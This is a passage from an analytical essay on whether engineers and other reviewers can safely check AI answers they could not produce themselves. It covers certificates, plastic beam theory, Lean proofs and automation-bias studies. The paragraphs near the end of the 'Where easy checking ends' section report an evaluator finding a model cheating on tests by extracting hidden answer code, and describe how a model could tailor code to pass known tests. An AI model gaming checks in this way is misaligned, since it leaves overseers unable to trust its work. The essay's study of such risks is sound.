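Jonathan Paulson objects in the comments on Wentworth's post that people outsource thinking all the time. The chief executive of Boeing could not fully design a modern plane, yet Boeing makes planes that work. Wentworth replies that a leader need only have been able to do any individual piece, down to the level of standardised parts, rather than everything at once. He guesses that Steve Jobs basically could at Apple. He knows of nobody like that at Boeing, so he expects its planes to be "wildly suboptimal all over the place". This reply is weak where safety is concerned, because although Boeing's planes may well be worse than they could be, airliners in general have become very safe without leaders who could do every piece of the work.

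A better reply is that the organisation contains people who could do each part, even if no one person could do them all. Hardwig describes a particle-physics experiment whose report had 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. One participant told him that no single university or national laboratory could have done the experiment. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the article. Hardwig suggests that in such cases perhaps the community knows the result and no individual member does.

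He also says that a chain of people trusting each other must end with someone who has the evidence. In an aircraft company, the chief engineer trusts the head of structures, who trusts the analyst who did the wing calculation. If the analyst used an AI model to save time on work she could have done herself, the chain still ends with her. If nobody in the company could have done the calculation, it ends with the model. Whether that is good enough depends on whether the model supplies some evidence, such as a written calculation that a specialist can go through line by line, or just a plate thickness with no working.

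Paulson's objection therefore succeeds against a rule that applies to individuals, such as North Carolina's, but only slightly weakens the case for one that applies to organisations. An organisation also needs someone who can check that the parts work together, which is a different skill from designing any of them.

Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, argues that a buyer often needs only to see that the finished product works. President Kennedy could have offered a prize for landing Americans on the Moon and bringing them back, and he could have known whether someone had won it without understanding rockets. Anyone can also see that an airliner flies, but one flight doesn't show that its wing will survive a gust it may meet once in twenty years. Safety-critical engineering is largely about such rare loads.

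### What would happen without the AI

The reproduction rule forbids AI where it would add most. A firm may use a model to speed up a routine beam calculation, but not to find a design that none of its engineers would have thought of. Supporters can reply that errors in such a design are also the hardest to spot, and that saving time on routine work is useful because it gives engineers more time for the difficult parts. This defence is fair, but it doesn't settle whether people would be safer without the model's help.

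Steven Byrnes raises that question about alignment research. If people are too ignorant to recognise a good solution from an AI, he says, they are also in trouble when they try to find one themselves, so their ignorance is no argument for doing without the AI. The same comparison can be put into symbols. Let *e* be the chance that the model's answer is dangerously wrong, *d* the share of such errors that the reviewer catches, and *h* the chance of a dangerous mistake without the AI. Leaving aside good advice that the reviewer wrongly rejects, and assuming she has something safe to do when she catches an error, using the AI is safer if

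e × (1 − d) < h.

According to premise 3, *d* is zero for a reviewer who could not solve the problem. Even if that were true, the AI would be the safer choice whenever *e* was smaller than *h*. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the alternative to using the AI is safer, and its supporters may take this for granted.

A ban is probably justified for the beam. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 1,000 of the model's unusual designs is dangerous, compared with one in 100,000 ordinary beams. The engineer would have to catch more than 99% of the dangerous designs to make the model's beams as safe as ordinary ones. The client would get a lighter beam but no added safety, so a ban would mean little more than using some extra steel.

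An emergency in which nobody present knows the answer is a harder test of the reproduction rule. Suppose that the operator's instinct about the cooling is wrong half the time, that the model's advice is wrong one time in ten, and that he cannot tell when the advice is wrong. If those are his only options, the rule raises his chance of a dangerous mistake from 10% to 50%. If he can also shut down, and a shutdown goes badly wrong one time in 100, then shutting down is much safer than either. He would have to catch more than 90% of the model's errors for its advice to be safer than a shutdown. The reproduction rule does no harm in this case, but a simpler rule, to shut down if you do not understand what is happening, would work just as well. The reproduction rule does the most harm where there is no safe way to stop, which is also where premise 4 gives it the most support.

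In a real emergency nobody knows these numbers. A model that is right nine times in ten on familiar faults could be much worse on one that nobody has seen before, and so could the operator. But he does know that the model's advice conflicts with his instinct. Even if he does not follow the advice, it could still be useful, because the conflict alone might persuade him to shut down sooner.

The comparison also changes if it covers years instead of minutes. Wentworth's answer to Byrnes is that people who want to hand a problem to an AI have usually not tried very hard to understand it. A plant that expects to rely on a model has less reason to keep a process engineer on call at night. A ban might push the company to hire one, and the proper comparison would then be between the model and the engineer. The ban only helps if the company does hire her, because otherwise the operator loses the model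 and has only his instinct to rely on.

### Judging the adviser instead of the advice

A reviewer who cannot judge an answer might still be able to judge its source. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes these two approaches and calls judging the answer extremely unpromising for a novice when experts disagree, because the experts' training gives them a large advantage. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, tries judging the source. His novice hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinions of his own in their field that he is prepared to rely on. The engineer would be in much the same position if the model's output was that the web is stable and a consultant disagreed. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use, but he was writing about human experts, and some of the evidence is much less useful for judging a model.

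A novice usually cannot judge the technical steps of an argument, but can see whether one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman treats this as a modest sign of greater expertise. He is more doubtful about speed and smoothness, because a practised speaker can have both without knowing much. A language model answers nearly everything quickly and smoothly, so the reviewer learns almost nothing from its manner. She can still check the parts of the argument within her own competence, such as whether the calculation starts from the right load.

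**Agreement.** A reviewer can easily ask a second model. Goldman shows with probability theory why this may be worth little. Let A mean that the first model approves the beam and B that the second one does. Their joint approval should shift her odds that the beam is safe by a factor of

[P(A | safe) / P(A | unsafe)] × [P(B | A, safe) / P(B | A, unsafe)].

Suppose each model approves 90% of safe beams and 10% of unsafe ones, and she starts at even odds that the beam is safe. One approval multiplies the odds by 9 and makes her 90% confident. If the second model also approves and reaches its verdict independently, the combined factor is 81 and her confidence rises to almost 99%. But if the second model always agrees with the first, right or wrong, the second bracket equals 1 and she stays at 90%. Models that learned from the same textbooks may well share misconceptions, and if they do, their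 agreement would rule out a random slip but not a shared error. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, disputes the general principle that experts who are not independent add nothing, and argues that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. He agrees that deciding by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea.

Degrees and licences show a novice that other experts have examined someone. The closest equivalent for a model is tool qualification, the evidence a safety standard requires before engineers may rely on a software tool's output. A reviewer has this evidence only if somebody has qualified the model for her type of problem. Good results on a general test are weak evidence that the model can handle a specific problem such as thin webs.

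**Interests and biases.** Goldman cites an analysis of studies on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reviewer can usually find out who sells a model and who produced its accuracy figures, but a bias in the model itself is harder to see. Wentworth points out that non-experts who rate a model's answers during training cannot reliably reward expert thinking, because they cannot recognise it. The model may then learn to produce answers that look right to non-experts, possibly including the reviewer.

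Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. A novice can therefore confirm that an expert was right without learning how she knew. Engineers at a chemical plant could test a model in the same way, by recording its diagnoses for a year without acting on them and comparing each one with the fault that the maintenance crew later found. The model's recommendations are harder to score, because nobody sees what would have happened if the operator had followed them.

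Buildings are much less suitable, since the load that exposes a bad beam may take decades to arrive. Even at the plant, the engineers would need about 3,000 cases without a dangerous error to be 95% confident that the model makes one less than once in 1,000 cases. Those cases would have to be similar to the ones that come next, and a strange disturbance is by definition different. The supplier may also have replaced the model before the engineers have seen that many cases.

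The reviewer therefore has some evidence of each kind, but the best of it is about routine problems, which she could often have solved herself. For the unusual beam, her most useful evidence is probably the verdict of a human specialist who reached it without seeing the model's answer.

### Which premises are empirical

Observation could settle much of the dispute, including the unstated premise about the alternative, but not all of it.

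| Premise | Kind of claim | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Errors that do not show | Empirical | How often models give wrong engineering answers that look right |
| 2. Someone must notice in time | A value judgement about acceptable harm, with an empirical part | Whether an inspection or an automatic device can stop the harm if the reviewer misses the error |
| 3. Only a solver can notice | Empirical | How many errors reviewers catch in problems they could and could not have solved |
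| 4. Someone must take over | Empirical, and different for each plant | Whether people can bring the plant to a safe state without understanding the fault |
| 5. Nobody can answer for what he does not understand | A judgement about responsibility | No accident statistics could settle it |
| Unstated: the alternative is safer | Empirical | Error rates with and without the AI on the same problems |

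Premise 3, as worded, is easy to refute, because it is false if even one reviewer catches an error in the solution to a problem she could not have solved. A more careful supporter would say that such reviewers catch too few errors to be relied on. That version is harder to dismiss, and how many errors reviewers must catch depends on how dangerous the alternative is.

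## Checking an answer one could not have produced

Premise 3, that only someone who can solve a problem can notice a wrong answer to it, is false for many problems in mathematics and computer science, because confirming an answer takes far less work and skill than finding it. The same is true of some problems in structural and process engineering. For such problems, a reviewer can have good grounds for accepting an AI model's answer even if she does not know how to find one herself.

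### Finding and confirming

Someone looking by hand for two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 might divide it by each prime number in turn. She would fail 23 times before reaching 89, which goes into 8,633 exactly 97 times. If somebody gives her 89 and 97, she can check them with one multiplication. The difference in work between finding the factors and checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. Nobody knows how to factor an arbitrary 600-digit number on ordinary computers in any practical time, yet a laptop can multiply two 300-digit factors in a fraction of a second. The person checking has to know what a factor is and how to multiply, but she doesn't need to know how to find factors.

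Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question an NP problem if, whenever the answer is yes, some extra information lets a computer confirm it quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. One example is whether a plant can fit 200 maintenance jobs into a 20-day shutdown with the crews it has. If a model proposes a schedule, the planner can check it day by day for missed jobs and double-booked crews.

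If the model answers that no such schedule exists, her job of checking is much harder. Nobody knows a form of short proof of "no" that works for all scheduling problems of this kind, so she would have to trust the model's search or carry out her own. Engineers often face the same imbalance, because it is usually easier to confirm that a design works than that no better design exists.

Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are harder to solve than to check, but nobody has proved or disproved this. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI claimed in October 2026 to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a related conjecture that limits how fast any program can solve one such problem. If the disproof is correct, solving may be faster than people thought, but it would not follow that solving is as easy as checking.

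### Answers that come with a certificate

A program can be written to always supply the extra information. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that take an input *x* and return an output *y* and a certificate *w*. A checker, which may be a much simpler program or a person working by hand, accepts the answer only if *w* proves that *y* is correct for *x*.

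Their first example is dividing the points of a network into two groups so that every link runs between the groups. An engineer meets this problem when she connects pumps to two power supplies and wants no pump to share a supply with one that backs it up. If a solution exists, the certificate lists the supply for each pump, and she checks that the pumps in each backup pair are on different supplies. If none exists, the certificate is a ring with an odd number of pumps, each backing up the next. The smallest such ring is three pumps that all back each other up. The supplies would have to alternate around the ring, so the first and last pumps would share a supply even though the last backs up the first. She can therefore confirm a "no" easily, unlike in the scheduling problem.

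She does not need to know why every impossible network contains an odd ring, or how the program found this one. McConnell and colleagues accept that the method may be "beyond the competence of the user to understand". But they insist that she understand why the certificate proves the answer, and they consider a simple checker insufficient without that. A rule requiring engineers to understand the check, rather than the solution, would be more precise than one requiring competence in general, and easier to meet than North Carolina's demand that they be able to reproduce the output.

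McConnell and colleagues were writing about conventional software, but the idea doesn't depend on how a program gets its answer. If a language model guessed 89 and 97, the numbers would be just as correct as if a program had calculated them.

The checker may also contain mistakes. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) proves mathematically that particular checkers are correct, which is feasible because they are small. One of its examples is a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 240 and 150 the answer is 30, and the certificate is the equation 30 = 2 × 240 − 3 × 150. Any number that divides both 240 and 150 must also divide the right-hand side, so no common divisor can be larger than 30. The user then only has to confirm that 30 divides both.

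Ordinary testing gives much weaker assurance because it covers only the inputs that somebody has tried. The widely used software library LEDA had a program that tested whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines. Neumann, Schmidt and Rizkallah report in *How to Trust the Output of Your Program* that people used this program intensively for years before anyone discovered an error in it. A certificate for each answer would have let users check every answer as it came out.

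Some checks are quick but incomplete. McConnell and colleagues trace the idea of certificates back to the medieval mathematician al-Khwarizmi, who described a partial check for multiplication. Many people learn a version at school in which they add up the digits of each number until a single digit is left. For 89 × 97 this gives 8 × 7 = 56, which reduces to 2, and the correct answer, 8,633, also reduces to 2. But so does the wrong answer 8,363, because swapping two digits doesn't change their sum. A reviewer who relies on a partial check should know which errors it cannot catch.

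More than 100 certifying algorithms existed when McConnell and colleagues wrote, but for many problems nobody had found one. A reviewer who asks a model for a certificate may therefore get nothing she can use. If the certificate fails the check, the answer may still be right and only the certificate wrong.

### A beam she can check by hand

Structural engineers have had something close to a certificate for decades. Under the lower-bound theorem of plasticity, a structure will not collapse if somebody can find a set of internal forces that balances the loads without exceeding the structure's strength anywhere. The theorem applies to materials, such as steel, that can deform permanently without breaking.

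Suppose that the engineer in the design case has a second beam to review, this time an ordinary one with a thick web. It is fixed rigidly at both ends, spans 8 metres and carries 30 kilonewtons per metre, including safety factors. It can resist a bending moment of 130 kilonewton-metres (kNm) in either direction at every point. The model proposes that the beam will carry its load with a moment of 120 kNm at each support and 120 kNm at midspan. She makes two checks:

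- **Balance.** Under an even load, the support moment and the midspan moment must add up to wL²/8. The model's figures give 120 + 120 = 240 kNm, and the load requires 30 × 8² / 8 = 240 kNm.
- **Strength.** The moment is nowhere larger than 120 kNm, which is below 130.

The beam is therefore strong enough in bending, and she did not need to work out how the load really spreads. The usual way to do that is an elastic analysis, which assumes that the steel springs back fully when the load comes off. It gives wL²/12 = 160 kNm at the supports and 80 kNm at midspan. An engineer who stopped there might reject the beam, because 160 kNm is more than 130 kNm.

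In an idealised beam, the moments at the ends would reach 130 kNm at a load of about 24 kilonewtons per metre. The ends would then yield and turn while still resisting 130 kNm, and the middle would take up more of the load. At 30 kilonewtons per metre, the moments would be 130 kNm at the supports and 110 kNm at midspan. The model's figures are therefore not the actual forces in the beam, but they still prove that it is safe, because the theorem requires only one possible set of forces.

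In *Plastic Theory*, Heyman (1998) describes experiments from 1914 that showed this behaviour. Kazinczy loaded two steel beams, each about 6 metres long and embedded at the ends, with successive layers of bricks. The concrete around the steel cracked first at the ends, which showed that the steel there was yielding. The beams then carried substantially more weight before they sagged badly. When Kazinczy removed the bricks, he found permanent kinks at both ends and in the middle. He concluded that such a beam cannot collapse until all three kinks have formed, and that it does not matter how rigidly the wall holds the ends, provided the embedment is strong enough for the kinks to develop. An elastic analysis would require a value for that rigidity, which is hard to measure in a real wall.

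The theorem can show that a beam is safe, but not that it is unsafe. If the model had proposed the elastic figures of 160 and 80 kNm, they would have passed the balance check and failed the strength check, even though the beam is the same and still safe.

Most structural engineers could do the elastic analysis of this beam in a few minutes, so the saving is small. In a frame with hundreds of members, finding a suitable set of forces takes much more skill or computing, but checking it still means adding up the forces and moments at each joint and along each member, and comparing them with the strengths.

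She does need to know when the theorem applies. The steel and its connections must be ductile, so that a point that has reached its limit keeps its strength while other parts take up load. A cast-iron beam is brittle and could snap at the supports. No part may buckle before the forces can redistribute, so the theorem cannot help with the thin-webbed beam in the design case, where the question is whether the beam will buckle. The displacements must also be small. The textbook *Structural and Stress Analysis, Second Edition* limits the theorems to structures whose change in shape does not affect the loading.

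Even then, the floor might sag too much to be usable. *Plastic Capacity Analysis by Hand* (2024), a set of university teaching notes, recommends the method for quick estimates of strength but warns that it leaves the deformations unknown. She would need to check the sag separately, along with the shear force at the supports. A bookkeeper could also add 120 and 120, but would not know that these checks are needed.

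### When the load is wrong

Now suppose that the floor will really carry 40 kilonewtons per metre, because the client has decided to store archives there. The supports and midspan together have to resist

40 × 8² / 8 = 320 kNm,

but they can resist only 130 + 130 = 260 kNm. The beam would collapse at 32.5 kilonewtons per metre, well before the shelves were full. Yet it passed the engineer's check, because she used 30. Her arithmetic was right and the theorem is sound.

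How she could have caught the error depends on where it came from. If the specification said 40 and the model misread it, she only had to take the load from the specification instead of from the model's calculation. If the specification itself said 30, she would have had to find out how the client meant to use the floor, because comparing the beam with the specification would not have revealed the error.

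The reproduction rule does not protect against the second kind of error. An engineer who designed the beam from first principles (the basic laws and methods of her field), without AI, would also have started from 30 and produced a beam that was too weak. If checking an AI's design is quicker than producing her own, she may have more time to ask the client about the archives. But a model that goes straight from a vague request to a finished beam may choose the load itself, and then people may never ask the client about it.

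### A check for the operator

The chemical plant operator may be able to do something similar before he follows the advice to cut the feed. He can ask what would happen in the worst case, if all the unreacted material reacted at once after the cut and the cooling removed no heat.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the vessel holds 500 kg of unreacted material and that each kilogram releases 400 kilojoules. The contents weigh 4,000 kg, and each kilogram takes 2.5 kilojoules to warm by one degree. The temperature would then rise by at most

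(500 × 400) / (4,000 × 2.5) = 20 °C.

If the vessel is now at 95 °C, it would peak at 115 °C, below its safe limit of 130 °C. On these figures, cutting the feed keeps the temperature within its limit whatever is causing the swings, so he can follow the advice without diagnosing them. He would still need a similar argument for the pressure.

The weak point in this check is the figure of 500 kg for unreacted material. If 1,500 kg had built up unnoticed, the vessel's temperature would rise by 60 °C to 155 °C. The process engineer could do the calculation in advance and leave him a chart of how much unreacted material is safe at each temperature, without having to foresee this disturbance.

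### Machine-checked proofs

A certificate can also be a complete mathematical proof. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI models write proofs that a computer checks step by step. If Lean accepts a proof that has no gaps or extra assumptions, the theorem follows from the rules of mathematics, however hard the argument is to follow. Engineers can use such proofs when they can state a requirement exactly, for example that a control program never opens two particular valves at once.

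Mathematics now offers a large test of how useful this is. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems and that many, but not all, had Lean proofs. OpenAI's smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, contains ten results that the company says solve long-standing open problems or make substantial progress on them.

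OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. Lean would have rejected a faithful translation of the faulty step.

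In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results OpenAI published had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but worried about serious errors in the rest. Another mathematician, Melissa Lee, wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. A reader in his position can still be confident of the theorem if it has a Lean proof, but otherwise must work through the text or wait for somebody who can.

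Lean does not check whether a theorem is worth having or whether its formal statement means what people think it means. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him. In engineering, the greater danger is a formal statement that doesn't capture what people meant. For example, a requirement that two valves must never be open at the same time is satisfied by a control program that never opens either. The proof would be valid, but if one of them were a relief valve, the vessel could burst. Somebody who knows the plant has to read the formal statement and think about what it permits.

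The explanation that comes with a proof may be wrong even when the proof is correct. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0, and asked it to put the proof into Lean. The model instead returned a correct proof with the right factors. Lean accepted that proof, but the user's argument was still wrong.

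Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's announced solution of a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the paper requires bounds on four extra derivatives of a function, but the corresponding Lean code requires five and so proves a weaker result. Another estimate differs in both its content and its proof. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong, only that the Lean code does not show it to be right. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI has replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times.

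They attribute the mismatches to how people use AI to write Lean proofs. The AI revises its code until Lean accepts a proof, which doesn't have to follow the original argument. If that argument is wrong, the AI can succeed only by finding a different one. *Unit* (2026), which presents a new proof-checking program, tries to make the comparison easier by matching named steps in the formal proof with steps in a detailed written one. A person still has to decide whether the two mean the same thing.

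The mismatch may not matter to an engineer who only needs to know that the valve program meets its requirement. It matters when another engineer changes the program five years later and uses the written explanation to decide which parts are safe to alter, because the proof may depend on a part that the explanation does not mention. She would have to run a new proof on the changed program before trusting it.

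### Where easy checking ends

The beam with the wrong load and the valves that never open both passed valid checks against a poor specification. Other answers are hard to check even against a good specification.

If a model lists the loads on a roof as the roof's own weight, snow and maintenance workers, the engineer can confirm each figure from a standard. She may still not notice that the list omits wind, which can lift a light roof off its supports. Nothing on the list shows whether it is complete, so her knowledge of roofs helps more than any certificate. The same problem affects any list of hazards.

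**Physics models that nobody has tested.** The operator's heat calculation covers only the reaction that the plant is meant to run. If the contents start to decompose at 110 °C and release much more heat, the calculated peak of 115 °C would be hot enough to start this second, worse reaction. Repeating the calculation would not reveal the danger, because it leaves out decomposition. A chemist would have to heat a sample in a laboratory and measure what happens.

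A reviewer can check a detailed computer simulation by putting its results back into the equations and confirming that they fit, which is often much easier than solving the equations. This shows that the program did the mathematics properly. Experiments under similar conditions are still needed to check whether the equations describe a real vessel, or a real steel plate with dents in it. An AI model that proposes unusual designs will often go outside the range in which anyone has done those experiments.

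An AI model can tune its output to the check. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR estimated the length of software task that the model completes half the time at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

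A model cannot get a wrong answer past a complete check unless it can tamper with the checker or its inputs. Any two whole numbers that multiply to 8,633 are factors of it, however the model found them. Passing a partial check does not guarantee that an answer is correct. If an engineer accepts a control program because it passes 50 known tests, a model can write one that recognises those cases and fails on others. She can hold some tests back, but this helps only if the model has no access to them, and she learns less from them each time she returns the program with a list of the ones it failed.

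The tasks below run roughly from easiest to hardest to check, assuming the reviewer knows the field and has time.

| Task for the model | Ease of checking | What the reviewer can confirm | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit maintenance jobs into a shutdown | Easy | Every job has a crew and no crew has two jobs at once | Whether the job list is right, and whether a shorter schedule exists |
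| Assign pumps to two power supplies | Easy, even if the answer is "impossible" | Each pair of pumps, or the odd ring | Whether the list of which pump backs up which is right |
| Show that an ordinary ductile beam is strong enough | Easy for a structural engineer | Balance and strength | The true load, buckling and sag |
| Write a control program with a formal proof | Easy to run the proof, harder to read its statement | The program meets the formal requirement | Whether the requirement is the right one, and whether the valves and sensors behave as assumed |
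| Calculate stresses with finite-element software | Moderate | The support forces add up to the loads | Local stresses, and whether the supports are realistic |
| Recommend cutting the feed to a reactor | Moderate if somebody has prepared a chart | The worst temperature rise from the known reaction | The amount of unreacted material, and other reactions |
| Design a beam with an unusually thin web | Hard | The load that one full-size specimen carries, or a specialist's analysis | Whether other beams have worse dents |
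| Predict how a plant behaves outside tested conditions | Very hard without experiments | The results fit the equations | Whether the equations fit the plant |
| List everything that could go wrong | No complete check exists | Each hazard on the list is real | Whether a hazard is missing |

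## How often people catch the errors of an AI adviser

Making an answer easy to check helps only if someone checks it properly. Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how well people check advice by deliberately giving them wrong advice. The results bear on the careful version of premise 3, that reviewers who could not have solved a problem catch too few errors to be relied on. The results also show how often people miss errors in problems they could have solved easily.

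### Experiments before language models

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a classic experiment on automation bias, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. In the experiment, 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press the correct button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on six others. The experimenters told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were.

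Students with the aid missed an average of 41% of the events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3%. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Skitka calls missing an event an error of omission and following a wrong instruction an error of commission. An engineer would make an error of omission if she did not notice that a model had left wind out of a list of roof loads, and an error of commission if she accepted the model's wrong figure for the snow load.

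The aid made the students worse at noticing the events it missed, but more accurate overall. Those with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and those without it to about 84.

Professional pilots were no more sceptical in a related experiment. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that pilots on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco received a false message that an engine was on fire. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. Virtually all of them shut down an engine, but in a questionnaire afterwards they said the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

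*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that in 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced such errors to how human attention works rather than to carelessness. If they are right, telling reviewers to be careful will not help much. The paper also cites a 2023 field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance made performance 19 percentage points worse on tasks outside the AI's ability. That figure measures the harm from using AI on the wrong task, not the share of the AI's errors that the consultants caught.

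### How much more experts catch

Most recent experiments with trained people are in medicine, and there is less evidence on plant operators. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant, where one of four groups of 23 people had AI decision support. Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering rather than working operators.

The clearest comparison of experts and novices comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

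| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right. A hospital with a good AI system could therefore replace its experienced radiologists with beginners and see almost no change in accuracy until the system made a mistake.

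Other experiments found that training or expertise helps, but how much it helps varies widely. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents at two levels of training on written breast-imaging cases. The odds of following a misleading estimate were 0.09 times as high for the more senior residents as for the junior ones. If half of the juniors were misled, about 8% of the seniors would be. With so few participants, the true effect could be much smaller.

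*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, tutors did modestly better, answering wrongly 66% of the time compared with 75.5% for the public. The two groups did not differ significantly when they worked without suggestions, so the questions may not have tested what tutors are good at.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that cadets at the US military academy at West Point followed wrong advice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Most discussion of automation bias overlooks the rejection of correct advice, which is important in deciding whether a reviewer makes a system safer.

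*EduPanel* (2026) tested how well experts caught errors that researchers had planted in an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of these errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points, but only 29% of those that were off by two. Similarly, an engineer checking by hand is far more likely to catch a tenfold error in a bending moment than a 20% error in the strength of a thin web, though the smaller error could still bring down the beam.

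### Experts who rely on AI too much

General training in how AI works does not seem to be enough for people to catch its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received ones with deliberate errors in three cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted the recommendations.

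The physicians whose AI advice contained errors scored 14 percentage points lower for diagnostic reasoning than those whose advice did not, and they listed the correct diagnosis first 18 points less often. These averages cover all six cases, but only three had errors. If the errors did not affect performance in the other three, the loss in the cases with errors was about twice as large. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether the physicians would have done better on their own.

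Expertise also tends to be narrow. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn that experts over-rely on AI especially when a task is slightly outside their field, as when an experienced programmer uses an AI agent (a model that carries out several steps by itself) to write in an unfamiliar programming language. The engineer in the design case is in a similar position. The paper also cites research in which experienced developers who supervised such agents took shortcuts, treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. People who have to approve many steps in a row may stop paying attention to them.

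*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports on two studies in which people often relied on AI recommendations appropriately for easy decisions but accepted far too many wrong ones for difficult decisions. Over-reliance also grew with repeated use, even when people used the AI only briefly and over a longer period. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify. These findings support the careful version of premise 3, but they also suggest that over-reliance depends on how hard the answer is to check, although in the experiments, problems that are hard to check are usually hard to solve as well.

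Reviewers who can solve a problem may still accept a wrong answer to it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, measures automation bias by counting how often wrong AI output leads people to abandon a correct judgement they had made unaided. North Carolina's rule would not have prevented these mistakes, because the people who made them met its requirement.

Some evidence also suggests that experiments exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result, or experts on tasks unlike their real work. Where experts did realistic tasks, the bias was much weaker or absent. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check carefully. An engineer who could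 lose her licence does have a reason, but the pilots who shut down an engine were also doing something close to their real job.

### Pairs that do worse than one partner alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed worse than the better of the two alone. MIT Sloan, the researchers' business school, reports that combinations were most likely to succeed at creating content and at tasks where people outperform the AI. Since the average result was a loss, combinations must generally have done worse than the AI alone where the AI was better than people.

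The result from Vaccaro and colleagues is a problem for anyone who wants a human in the loop mainly for problems that people cannot solve, since the AI is then likely to perform better than the human. Someone who often cannot tell good advice from bad will reject some of the good and accept some of the bad. But Vaccaro and colleagues compare the pair with whichever of the two does better alone, which is a demanding standard. A person with AI may do much better than the same person alone and still do worse than the AI alone. Experimenters also usually know the right answers, whereas an organisation choosing between an engineer and a model may not know which is better.

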